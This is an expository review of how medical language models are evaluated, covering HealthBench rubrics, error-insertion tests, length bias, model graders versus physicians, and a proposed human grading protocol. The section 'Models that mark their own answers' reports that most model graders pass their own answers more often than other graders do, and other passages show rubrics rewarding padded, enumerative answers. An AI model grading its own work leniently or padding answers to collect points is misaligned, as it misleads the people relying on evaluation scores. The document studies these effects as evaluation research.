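| Source | Mean length (tokens) | Correctness, whole answer | Correctness, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 106 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 124 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 170 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The physicians' answers were the shortest, and they went from last place to first when raters judged one sentence at a time. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers had mistaken length for correctness, a bias described earlier. But the study didn't vary length separately from content, so the physicians' answers may instead have ranked last because they left out things that the raters thought a correct answer needed. Raters can't penalise an omission when they judge one sentence at a time.

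### Better measurement or an easier question

The high agreement on sentences may be due more to the large share of answers rated correct than to the method. For yes-or-no verdicts, Randolph's kappa is the same as PABAK, so 0.88 to 0.90 means that raters agreed on 94% or 95% of answers. The average correctness rating by sentence was about 0.97, and two raters who each passed 97% of answers at random would agree 94% of the time.

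For whole answers, a kappa of 0.74 means about 83% agreement, compared with roughly 78% expected by chance at the average rating. Average ratings aren't exactly pass rates, so these calculations are rough, but they suggest that raters agreed more about sentences largely because the sentences had so little wrong with them.

Even a real increase in agreement can come from asking raters an easier question. They only have to check whether an answer recommends carbimazole, for example, because the rubric's author has already decided how serious that mistake is. This is an improvement if the author is right, since a model's score no longer depends on which rater marks it. But poorly chosen weights affect every score without causing raters to disagree. Raters can also disagree on simple questions, as physicians marking HealthBench criteria did in 22.5% of cases, as described earlier.

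A better test of a rubric is whether the score falls when the answer gets worse. Metwally and McDuff report one such test with data from 141 people with metabolic conditions. A model answered health questions using each person's full data, then answered them again without key test results and with instructions not to use personal data. An automated grader using yes-or-no criteria consistently scored the second set lower, while the differences on Likert scales were smaller and inconsistent.

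This is stronger evidence than agreement between raters, but the test favors the method. The researchers designed their evaluation with personal data in mind, and the altered answers lacked that data. The result shows that specific criteria can detect a fault they cover, but not whether they would detect faults that nobody expected.

### HealthBench

OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. Each conversation has its own physician-written rubric, in which a criterion can be worth anything from −10 to 10 points except 0. A model grader marks the criteria one by one, and the score for an answer is

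$$\frac{\text{points for all the criteria met}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}$$

The thyroiditis example uses this formula. An answer can score below zero if it meets enough negative criteria, but a model's average score can't be negative.

Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but some apply to many. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader and compared its marks with physicians'. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

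*MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on training medical models, repeated the comparison with a newer grader, Gemma-4-31B. The paper used the macro F1 score, which averages how well the grader identifies criteria that physicians marked as met and how well it identifies those they marked as not met. A perfect grader would score 1. Gemma scored 0.698, and the physicians scored 0.672 when compared with one another.

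However, the physicians in this comparison marked only the 34 general criteria. Good agreement on those doesn't show that a grader marks the other criteria correctly, and the same paper gives a reason for doubt. It compared its own graders' scores for answers from the model gpt-oss-120b with the score OpenAI had published for that model at the same reasoning setting.

| Grader | Full HealthBench (%) | General criteria only (%) |
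|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's own run) | 53.0 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 90.1 |

Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the general criteria and more lenient on the others, so no single correction would make their scores comparable. Gemma and Qwen graded the same answers, yet their full scores differ by more than 9 points. The score therefore still depends on the grader's leniency, even when the answer is broken into criteria.

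HealthBench has also become less useful as models have improved. GPT-4o scored 32.0% and o3 scored 59.8% in a chart that OpenAI published with gpt-oss-120b. In November 2026, the InclusionMed researchers left HealthBench out of their index because it barely distinguished between eight models of very different strength, from Grok 4.3 to GPT-6 Astra. The standard deviation of their scores was no more than 4 points.

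HealthBench Professional, the successor to HealthBench, has 525 tasks based on questions from clinicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores from the launch in April 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians, and physicians' answers scored 43.7.

Scores have risen since then. *InclusionMed* divides the tasks into five kinds of clinical work, and GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61.4 on each, so its overall score must be at least that high. It also scored highest of the ten leading models in all six named specialties, from 56.5 in paediatrics to 74.0 in obstetrics and gynaecology. All ten models scored higher on communicating with patients (a median of 69.1) than on clinical decisions (55.5), so a model can have a high overall score even if its medical judgement is weaker.

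### Errors that no criterion mentions

In the thyroiditis example, the score rose to 77% when the rubric's author didn't anticipate the carbimazole mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often rubrics miss errors in this way in three medical benchmarks. They had o3 answer the questions and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite insert one error into each answer without using the rubric. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, invented studies and advice to wait when a patient needs urgent care. Each benchmark's usual grader then marked both the original and the altered answers.

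| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Original scored higher (%) | Same score (%) | Version with the error scored higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1 | 57.7 | 11.2 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1 | 76.6 | 7.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0 | 89.2 | 3.7 |

Even these figures probably overstate how many errors the rubrics detected. When GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers again on another day, the outcome changed for 13% of the pairs, so some of the differences are noise. If noise favours each version equally often, only about 20% of the errors really lowered the score in HealthBench, 9% in LiveMedBench and 3% in HealthBench Professional. These estimates are rough because an inserted error can occasionally earn points, for instance when advice to make an unnecessary trip to hospital meets a criterion about urgency.

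Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Their doubts were mainly about errors involving invented evidence, overconfidence, extra diagnoses or unnecessary urgency.

In HealthBench, how often the original answer scored higher than the one with an error depended heavily on the type of error. The original scored higher in 73% of pairs when the error was advice to wait with an urgent problem, in 61% when it was a wrong treatment, and in only 20% when it was a wrong dose. In another 12% of the wrong-dose pairs, the answer with the error scored higher. Reviewers agreed that the dose errors could change treatment, so the low figure doesn't come from trivial mistakes. A physician writing a rubric can predict that an answer should send a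 patient with chest pain to hospital, but can't predict every number that a model might get wrong.

HealthBench Professional averages about two criteria per question and HealthBench about eleven, which helps explain why ties were much more common in the newer test. But adding criteria doesn't solve the problem. On HealthBench questions with up to six criteria, the original scored higher in 88% of the pairs that weren't tied. With 16 or more criteria, there were fewer ties, but the original scored higher in only 68% of the remaining pairs. The extra criteria mostly gave the grader more chances to change its verdict on something unrelated to the error.

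#### The same pairs with three graders

To find out whether GPT-4.1 was the problem, Farrow and colleagues had two other models mark 2,039 HealthBench pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2 had inserted the errors in this set.

| Grader | Original scored higher (%) | Same score (%) | Version with the error scored higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8 | 59.9 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.8 | 51.6 | 8.6 |
| GLM 5.2 | 40.9 | 42.0 | 17.2 |

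Gemini did best, but a tie was still its most common result. Compared with Gemini, GLM preferred the original slightly more often but also preferred the version with the error twice as often. A better grader therefore helps somewhat, but it can't deduct points for a mistake that no criterion covers.

Any two graders agreed on 85% to 90% of individual criteria but gave the same outcome (win, tie or loss) for only 51% to 59% of pairs. Outcomes differed more often because changing the mark on one of eleven criteria is enough to turn a tie into a win or a loss. The graders agreed more on criteria written for one question (88% to 91%) than on general ones (71% to 82%). General criteria, such as whether an answer is accurate overall, leave the grader to rely on its own medical knowledge.

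Farrow and colleagues also tried two remedies. In one, they added a criterion for each of their error types, which raised detection to 91% for invented evidence and 62% for wrong treatments. But these criteria specified what kind of error to look for, and the grader often flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones.

The other remedy was to check each claim in an answer against a web search. On 380 pairs that had received equal rubric scores, this method flagged about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had checked whether those claims were false, so the method's false alarm rate is unknown.

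### Points for naming everything

A rubric that only adds points favours long answers. Suppose it gives one point for each of 20 useful tests. A physician who orders eight of them and nothing else scores 40%. A model that lists 30 tests, 17 of them useful, scores 85%. If the rubric also subtracted a point for each unnecessary test, the model would score 20%.

In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the writer allenlimd raises this objection to a 2026 study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues. On cases about managing patients, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 89% and physicians 34%. One question in the rubric offered 19 points for investigating unexplained weight loss, with no deduction for unnecessary tests. A scan of the abdomen and pelvis earned one point, as did asking whether the patient could afford food. The physicians' scores also came from an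 earlier publication, so the model and the physicians did not have the same graders.

An example from another part of the study supports the objection. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. The plan still received 1 point out of 2, the score for a helpful plan.

Brodeur and colleagues caution that existing benchmarks may overstate how well models would handle the messy information of real practice. They also acknowledge that the model's advantage was not robust for diagnoses that doctors must not miss, or for another set of diagnostic cases. A high score on an additive rubric still requires knowledge, since a model can't name 17 useful tests without knowing which tests are relevant.

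The study's emergency department experiment is the best evidence that listing doesn't fully explain the model's advantage. It measured how often the correct diagnosis came first for 76 real patients, so a long list could not help. At triage, o1 was right in 67.1% of cases and two attending physicians in 55.3% and 50.0%. By admission, when everyone had more information, the figures were 81.6%, 78.9% and 69.7%. allenlimd calls the model and the physicians equivalent at that point, but one physician was still 12 points behind. Additive scoring may account for much of the 55-point gap on the management cases, but the model also did better in this experiment, which did not use additive scoring.

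OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) tries to limit the problem by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so an answer of 5,000 characters loses 8.8 points. *MeditronFO* applied the same rate to the original HealthBench, with a matching bonus for answers under 2,000 characters, and some of its results changed considerably.

| Base model | Mean length before and after medical training (characters) | Gain in score (points) | Gain after adjusting for length (points) |
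|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 1,644 to 5,023 | 16.1 | 6.1 |
| Apertus-70B | 3,250 to 5,061 | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 2,233 to 4,534 | 3.5 | −3.3 |

The training seemed to improve EuroLLM-22B until the researchers adjusted the scores for answer length. But a fixed deduction for length penalizes useful warnings as well as padding, so the adjusted scores aren't necessarily more accurate.

The length deduction may also affect which model ranks first. Claude Opus 5.5 met more of the HealthBench Professional criteria for medical accuracy than GPT-6 Astra before the deduction (77.4% and 75.6% by weight) and many more of those for completeness (84.2% and 73.9%). GPT-6 Astra scored higher in every named specialty once the deduction was applied. The two sets of figures combine the criteria differently, so length may not be the only reason for the change.

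The deduction also doesn't always prevent padding from raising a score. If a rubric's positive criteria total 20 points, meeting one more 5-point criterion raises the score by 25 percentage points, as much as the deduction for 8,500 extra characters. Deducting points for each unnecessary test would be more precise, but the rubric writer would have to predict which unnecessary tests a model might name. Asking everyone for the five most useful tests is easier, and it keeps an answer from earning points just by being longer.

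## Language models as graders of open-ended answers

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models without answer options and collected nearly 31,000 answers. A clinician marking one answer a minute would need more than 500 hours to get through them. That study, HealthBench and many others used a model as the grader because it is much faster and cheaper.

A model grader usually receives the question, the answer key or a rubric, the answer to grade, and instructions. For the invented thyroid case from the first section, the key would be "subacute thyroiditis" and the answer might be "de Quervain thyroiditis". The instructions might be to accept synonyms, reject answers less specific than the key, and return only "correct" or "incorrect".

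In an early medical test, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro graded 2,288 short answers by medical students (Grévisse, 2024, *LLM-based automatic short answer grading in undergraduate medical education*). Gemini gave 68% of the available points on average, the same as the teachers, because its lenient and severe mistakes cancelled out. The teachers had given full marks to only 72% of the answers that Gemini gave full marks. GPT-4 gave slightly lower grades overall, but the teachers agreed with 91% of its full marks. That figure rose to 98% when GPT-4 was given the teacher's grade, so a fair test has to hide the human grades from the model.

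### Nine model graders and ten physicians

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* compares model graders with physicians in unusual detail. It introduces MedQADE, a test of 3,800 questions taken from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state exam. Each question is a sentence with one blank for a word or short term.

In December 2025, five models each answered every question, for a total of 19,000 answers. The researchers chose mostly questions where no model had reproduced the flashcard's answer word for word, to get more wrong answers and more unusual wording. Accuracy, as marked by the physicians, ranged from 17.8% for Gemma 3 4B to 66.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These scores are probably lower than they would have been on a random selection of questions.

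Ten physicians marked answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. All ten marked the answers to the same 200 questions, and two marked the answers to each of the other 3,600. Another physician joined the two when they didn't reach a majority, which happened for 2,770 of 18,000 answers.

Nine models then marked all 19,000 answers in February and March 2026, using the same criteria. One example in the instructions is a question about which vitamin is important for blood clotting. "Phylloquinone" is correct because it is a chemical name for vitamin K, but "fat-soluble vitamins" is too general. The physicians and the models could see the flashcard's answer, but only as guidance, so they also had to rely on their own medical knowledge.

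On the 200 shared questions, pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of answers on average, with a mean kappa of 0.612. Comparing that 84.1% with a model's agreement with the panel's majority would be misleading, because a majority tends to make fewer mistakes than an individual. If every rater is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, two raters will agree on 82% of answers (both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%). But a majority of nine such raters is almost always right, so a single rater will agree with it about 90% of the time.

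The researchers therefore calculated a leave-one-out reference by comparing each physician's marks with the majority of the other nine. The average kappa was 0.709. The table compares this with each model's agreement with the majority of all ten physicians. Abstention rates cover all 19,000 answers.

| Grader | Kappa | Agreement (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, leave-one-out | 0.709 | 88.3 | – |
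| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 87.8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 84.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.602 | 83.0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.595 | 83.6 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.560 | 82.1 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.558 | 81.0 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.541 | 82.0 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.444 | 78.8 | 4.23 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 69.2 | 6.41 |

Two of the models would seem to outperform the physicians when compared with the pairwise figure of 0.612, but none does when compared with 0.709. Gemini 3 Flash comes close, and its 95% interval of 0.619 to 0.754 means it could be somewhat worse than a typical physician or slightly better. The comparison also favours the physicians a little, because it excludes answers on which a rater abstained, and physicians could skip answers they were unsure about while Gemini 3 Flash marked everything.

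Combining graders hardly helped. Among many combinations of three, five and seven models, the best majority vote had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. All nine models ran with little or no reasoning, and none is among the strongest models available in December 2026, so current graders may do better. But the answers were very short, and longer ones give a grader more chances to make mistakes.

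### Models that mark their own answers

Five of the nine graders had also answered the questions, so the researchers could test for self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own answers. They compared each grader's marks for its own answers with the average mark that graders from other model families gave the same answers. Four of the five passed their own answers more often than the graders from other families did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, passed its own answers 4.4 points less often.

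Graders also tended to favour other models from their own family. In five of six comparisons, a grader was more lenient towards such a model than graders from other families were, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was 6.2 points stricter towards Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These differences may overstate favouritism because they include a grader's general leniency. If a grader passes its own answers 10 points more often than outside graders do, but also passes other models' answers 8 points more often, only the 2-point difference is self-preference and would distort a ranking. A better measure would compare a grader's leniency towards its own answers with its leniency towards other models' answers.

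Self-preference may arise because a model makes the same mistake when answering and when grading. For example, it may wrongly recommend carbimazole for subacute thyroiditis, then accept that answer as a grader. This is a simpler explanation than the model recognising its own writing, and the answers in MedQADE were only a word or a short term, so they had little style to recognise.

Whatever the cause, the effect can be large enough to change which model ranks higher. When physicians graded the answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.4 points higher than GPT-5 Nano, so a grader that gave an extra 10 points to GPT-5 Nano alone would reverse their order.

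### Abstaining from a verdict

Seven of the nine graders abstained on no more than 0.51% of answers, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never abstained. Physicians abstained more often on harder questions, with the median physician's rate rising from 2.7% on the easiest to 13.7% on the hardest.

Researchers can use a grader's abstentions to find answers that need another look. If a grader always returns a verdict, they can't distinguish its guesses from its confident judgments. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B abstained more often, but they were the least accurate graders, and their abstentions had little relation to how hard physicians found the question. GPT-5 Nano's abstention rate rose with difficulty, but only from 0.08% to 1.38%.

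Specialisation partly explains the contrast with physicians. Eight of the ten physicians worked in neurology departments, while the flashcards cover the whole medical exam, so the physicians had good reason to abstain on some subjects. The study also didn't test whether raters abstained on answers they would otherwise have graded incorrectly, and a grader that abstained at random would only leave more work for people.

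### How grading errors change an accuracy score

A grader can reject a right answer or pass a wrong one. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The accuracy it reports is, on average,

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true})$$

Suppose a grader passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.80. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, then out of 100 answers the grader passes 57 of the 60 right ones and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, and the measured accuracy is 65%. If another model's true accuracy is 90%, the grader passes 85.5 of the 90 right answers and 2 of the 10 wrong ones, and the measured accuracy is 87.5%.

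The same grader therefore raises the weaker model's score and lowers the stronger one's, shrinking the gap between them from 30 points to 22.5. Its two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true accuracy of 80%. The errors also distort comparisons between formats. If the weaker model scores 80% with answer options, removing them lowers its true accuracy by 20 points, but the measured drop is only 15.

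Solving the equation for the true accuracy gives a correction:

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the weaker model, the corrected accuracy is (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75, or 60%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to model graders. Researchers estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from a sample of answers that people have also marked.

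That sample limits how precise the correction can be. Suppose clinicians mark 200 of the weaker model's answers and find 120 right and 80 wrong. Even if the grader then marks an unlimited number of further answers, the 95% interval for the corrected accuracy is about ±5.6 percentage points, compared with about ±6.8 from the clinicians' marks alone. For a single model, the grader's extra work adds little precision. The correction saves more work if the same sample can be used to correct the scores of many models.

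#### Error rates that differ by model

Using one sample of answers to correct several models' scores assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates for all of them. Suppose models A and B both have a true accuracy of 80%. The grader passes 95% of right answers from either model and 20% of A's wrong answers, but it passes 50% of B's wrong answers because they sound more convincing. Their measured scores are then 80% for A and 86% for B. If researchers correct B's score with the error rates measured on A's answers, they get 88%, which increases B's false lead from 6 points to 8.

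*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real example of this problem. Two graders marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Fiedler measured each grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction. A perfect grader scores 1, and a grader whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0.

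On mathematics questions, the grader Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 for Gemma's answers and 0.67 for Qwen's, so sharing a sample between the two models was reasonable. On biology questions, it scored only 0.18 for Gemma's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's, and the other grader, Mistral Large, scored 0.09 and 0.38. Dividing by 0.09 makes any mismatch about eleven times larger. In biology, a comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence.

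Separate samples for each model avoid this problem but remove much of the saving. They are also the only way to find out whether the error rates differ.

### Graders that match one clinician or one task

A grader's measured sensitivity and specificity depend on whose marks are treated as correct. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) compared a model grader with two clinicians on 100 answers about patient records, including extra borderline cases. One clinician accepted any answer whose core matched the reference, while the other required complete agreement on substance. The grader had a kappa of 0.957 with the strict clinician and 0.572 with the lenient one, who accepted 13 answers that both the grader and the strict clinician rejected. The researchers had chosen the strict standard in advance, so the higher figure is the right one for their purpose, but the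 same grader would be mediocre for a study that wanted the lenient standard.

Results also vary between tasks. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), model graders agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of verdicts across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini as graders on five clinical tasks. Each model agreed with physicians less than physicians agreed with each other on at least one task.

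Those graders were also harsher on some tasks than on others. Claude was the harshest of the three on published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, giving a mean score of 71% where physicians gave 88%, but the most lenient on emergency department cases. Gemini matched the physicians' mean of 74% on a set of landmark diagnostic cases but was 11 points too low on the journal cases. Adding a fixed number of points to correct a grader's scores on one test would therefore make its scores on another less accurate.

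Using several graders doesn't reliably solve this. In Afrasyab's study of incomplete conversations, the stricter clinician failed 24 of 50 answers, and GPT-5.5 passed 17 of those 24. Requiring four model graders to pass an answer unanimously roughly halved the number of such mistakes and gave a kappa of 0.56 with that clinician, but Grok, one of the four, reached 0.55 alone. When only two of the four had to pass an answer, kappa fell to 0.30. With only 50 answers, these differences are uncertain. In a larger comparison by Williams and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), combining graders improved agreement with clinicians only slightly. Even the best of the five graders in that comparison reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the eleven criteria.

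### Whether a grader needs the knowledge it tests

A common objection is that model grading is circular. Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, argue that researchers would first have to test the grader's own medical knowledge, and that if a model knew enough to grade the answers, it would be better to have it answer the questions. They propose blinded review by doctors instead. Three of the four researchers work for John Snow Labs, whose medical models did well in their review, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

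The objection is strong when the grader has only the question and the answer, because it must then judge whether the answer is right and will tend to accept mistakes it would also make. With an answer key, the grader only has to decide whether the answer and the key mean the same thing. A model that cannot diagnose subacute thyroiditis might still match it to its other name, de Quervain thyroiditis.

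Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested this difference on hard mathematics questions. They measured agreement with the correct verdicts using Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the answer key and 0.98 with it. Qwen3-1.7B, which is about 400 times smaller, scored 0.97 with the key, much higher than DeepSeek-V3 without it.

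The researchers found a similar pattern on 619 questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. With the answer key, even a 4-billion-parameter model agreed with a human marker nearly as well as two human markers agreed with each other. Without it, more than 80% of strong graders' mistakes were accepting wrong answers. The human markers also used the key, so these results show that models can compare answers with the key but don't establish that the key was right.

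Chandak and colleagues saw no sign of self-preference when graders had the answer key. In MedQADE, where the flashcard's answer was only guidance, most graders favoured their own answers. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove that the key caused the difference, but the results are consistent with self-preference coming largely from a model making the same mistakes when it grades as when it answers.

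#### Evidence from medicine

If comparing answers takes little medical knowledge, even a simple program should be able to do some of it. In *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) tested such programs, rather than model graders, on 2,800 answers from 28 AI systems to patients' questions about their time in hospital. The programs measured how similar an answer was to another text, in wording or in meaning. Three experts also judged each answer.

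The best program compared each answer with one that a clinician had written. Its ranking of the systems by how well they answered the question had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.56 with the experts' ranking, so it put about 78% of pairs of systems in the same order as the experts did and reversed the other 22%, though the paper calls this a close match. A program that measured word overlap with important sentences from the patient's notes had a correlation of −0.39, which is worse than ranking the systems at random. Most of the useful medical knowledge was therefore in the clinician's answer. The researchers also caution that such measures are better for ranking systems than for judging individual answers.

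A rubric can supply missing knowledge in the same way. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had Qwen-3.5, GLM-5, Gemma-4 and Nemotron write treatment plans for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes. The same four models then scored every plan from 0 to 100 on seven questions, once with a rubric written for that patient and once without.

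Without the rubric, the mean score was between 74 and 78 on every question. With it, the means ranged from 27 to 66. The mean fell least, by about 8 points, on whether the plan took account of the patient's other diseases, and most, by about 50 points, on whether the drugs met Korean insurance rules. The graders may have had little information about those rules, yet they still scored the plans fairly high without the rubric.

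The rubric also helped graders tell good plans from bad ones. Models wrote half the plans with the help of reference documents. Graders scored these plans 10 to 17 points higher than the rest when they had no rubric, and 20 to 72 points higher when they had one. Telling graders to be strict was no substitute for the rubric, since without it the instruction lowered scores by only 1 to 4 points.

No clinician scored the plans, so the study can't show that the lower scores were more accurate. Graders with the rubric also scored each element separately, while those without it gave a single number, which may explain part of the difference in scores.

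#### When the grader disagrees with the key

A grader given the answer key doesn't always follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct keys with wrong ones and told 13 graders to mark answers against the new keys. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o followed the original keys 99.1% of the time but plausible wrong keys only 77.1% of the time. When the new key was an unrelated answer of the same general type, GPT-4o followed it 49.8% of the time, which is about chance. Many graders rejected answers that clearly matched the key because they judged the key to be wrong.

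GPT-5 was much more reliable, scoring 98.1% with plausible wrong keys and 95.3% with unrelated ones. Reasoning before the verdict also seemed to help. With unrelated keys, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 85.2%, compared with 49.3% for the non-reasoning version.

When the answer key is wrong, a grader that ignores it can give a medically correct mark. But when the key is right and the grader's knowledge is out of date, for example after a guideline changes the recommended drug, ignoring the key may lead the grader to mark the new advice wrong and the old advice right.

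A key is also less useful when a question has many good answers. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their original set to get questions with one clear answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a reference answer helped graders on single-answer questions. On news summaries, however, adding a correct reference summary removed most of the benefit of showing graders the original article. Several plans for managing a patient may be reasonable, so a grader with a single key has to judge whether a different plan is also acceptable, and the circularity objection applies again.

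## A grading protocol that limits error

Suppose researchers want to know which of two language models, A and B, answers medical questions more accurately. Each model answers the same 200 open-ended questions, and six clinicians grade the 400 answers. The steps below would keep grading error small, though some have better support than others.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Fix the scale and cut-off before seeing any answers | Published marks show how much the cut-off matters, but fixing it in advance is a convention from clinical trials |
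| Train raters on practice answers | Mostly convention |
| Hide which model wrote each answer | Experiments with false labels, though none measured accuracy marks |
| Have every rater mark both models | Arithmetic, and exam data on how much examiners differ |
| Give all raters some questions in common | Statistical theory |
| Let raters abstain | Mostly convention |
| Send disputes to another rater | Probability calculations |
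| Compare the models question by question | Statistical theory, and narrower intervals in real data |

### Before the marking starts

The researchers first remove any questions that make no sense without answer options. Then they write the marking rule. For short answers, a 4-point scale is enough:

- 4: correct, under any accepted name, with no errors
- 3: correct, with a minor error or omission that would not change the patient's care
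- 2: partly correct, but too vague or incomplete to act on
- 1: wrong

Scores of 3 and 4 count as correct. In the invented thyroid case, "de Quervain thyroiditis" gets a 4, "thyroiditis" a 2 and "Graves disease" a 1. The instructions need the most examples around the cut-off between 2 and 3. For longer answers, a list of yes-or-no criteria could replace the scale.

A study of Parkinson's disease shows why the cut-off has to be set first. In *Comparative performance of nine large language models on professional Parkinson’s disease tasks* (July 2026), Xie, Wei and colleagues gave 200 questions, only 43 of them open-ended, to nine models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Qwen3.6-plus. Two specialists rated the accuracy of all 1,800 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one.

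Each model received a rating of exactly 4 on between 73.5% and 88.0% of its answers. Every model's accuracy would therefore be at least 73.5% with a cut-off of 4 and at most 26.5% with a cut-off of 5. Xie and colleagues avoided this dependence on the cut-off by comparing the ratings themselves.

Next, the raters practise scoring. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, a study of nerve pain in diabetes, five pain clinicians scored 25 practice answers to questions that were not in the final set. They scored alone, then met to discuss their disagreements, such as whether an omission made an answer incomplete or unsafe. The study didn't compare trained raters with untrained ones, so it can't show whether the practice helped.

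Training can also teach all the raters the same mistake. Researchers should therefore plant errors in some practice answers and check whether the raters find them, as well as whether the raters agree.

*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* proposes QUEST, a procedure in which raters retrain and mark again until they reach a target such as a kappa of 0.7. A kappa of 0.7 is a poor target when most answers are good. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, raters gave identical scores to 98.2% of 110 answers on each of two clinical scales, yet weighted kappa was 0.49 because nearly all the answers received the same score. Under QUEST's example target, these raters would have to retrain because of two disagreements on each scale. A better check is how often raters put a practice answer on opposite sides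 of the cut-off.

### Who marks which answers

Three raters could each mark all 400 answers, for a total of 1,200 marks. Six raters can share the same amount of work:

- All six mark both models' answers to the same 50 questions, which takes 600 marks.
- Six raters form 15 possible pairs. Each pair marks both models' answers to 10 of the other 150 questions, which takes another 600 marks.

Each rater then marks 200 answers, half from each model, in random order, so differences in severity mostly cancel out when the models are compared. The 50 shared questions show how severe each rater is, and using six raters instead of three gives an unusual rater less influence. The drawback is that most answers are marked by only two raters.

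Raters can abstain, but they have to say why. If the subject is outside a rater's expertise, another rater marks the answer. If the question is faulty, the researchers decide whether to drop it for both models, without knowing how either model scored on it.

Leaving out the answers on which raters abstained would be a mistake. Suppose 150 of model B's 200 answers are correct, and raters abstain on 10 of its answers, only 2 of which are correct. Leaving out those 10 raises B's accuracy from 75% to 77.9% (148 of 190). If raters abstain less often on A's answers, B gains an unfair advantage.

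### Settling disputes

Two raters dispute an answer when they put it on opposite sides of the cut-off. To compare ways of settling disputes, suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct, and each rater independently judges 90% of both right and wrong answers properly. A single rater would report an accuracy of 74%, and two raters would disagree on 18% of answers.

| Method | Reported accuracy (%) | Effect on independence |
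|---|---|---|
| Discussion, where the senior rater always prevails | 74.0 | Lost, and the other rater adds nothing |
| Discussion, where the correct rater always prevails | 79.4 | Lost, but most errors disappear |
| Majority of three raters | 78.3 | Kept |
| Third rater for disputes only | 78.3 | Kept if the third rater can't see the earlier marks |
| Strictest mark of two raters | 65.0 | Kept, but the score is much too low |

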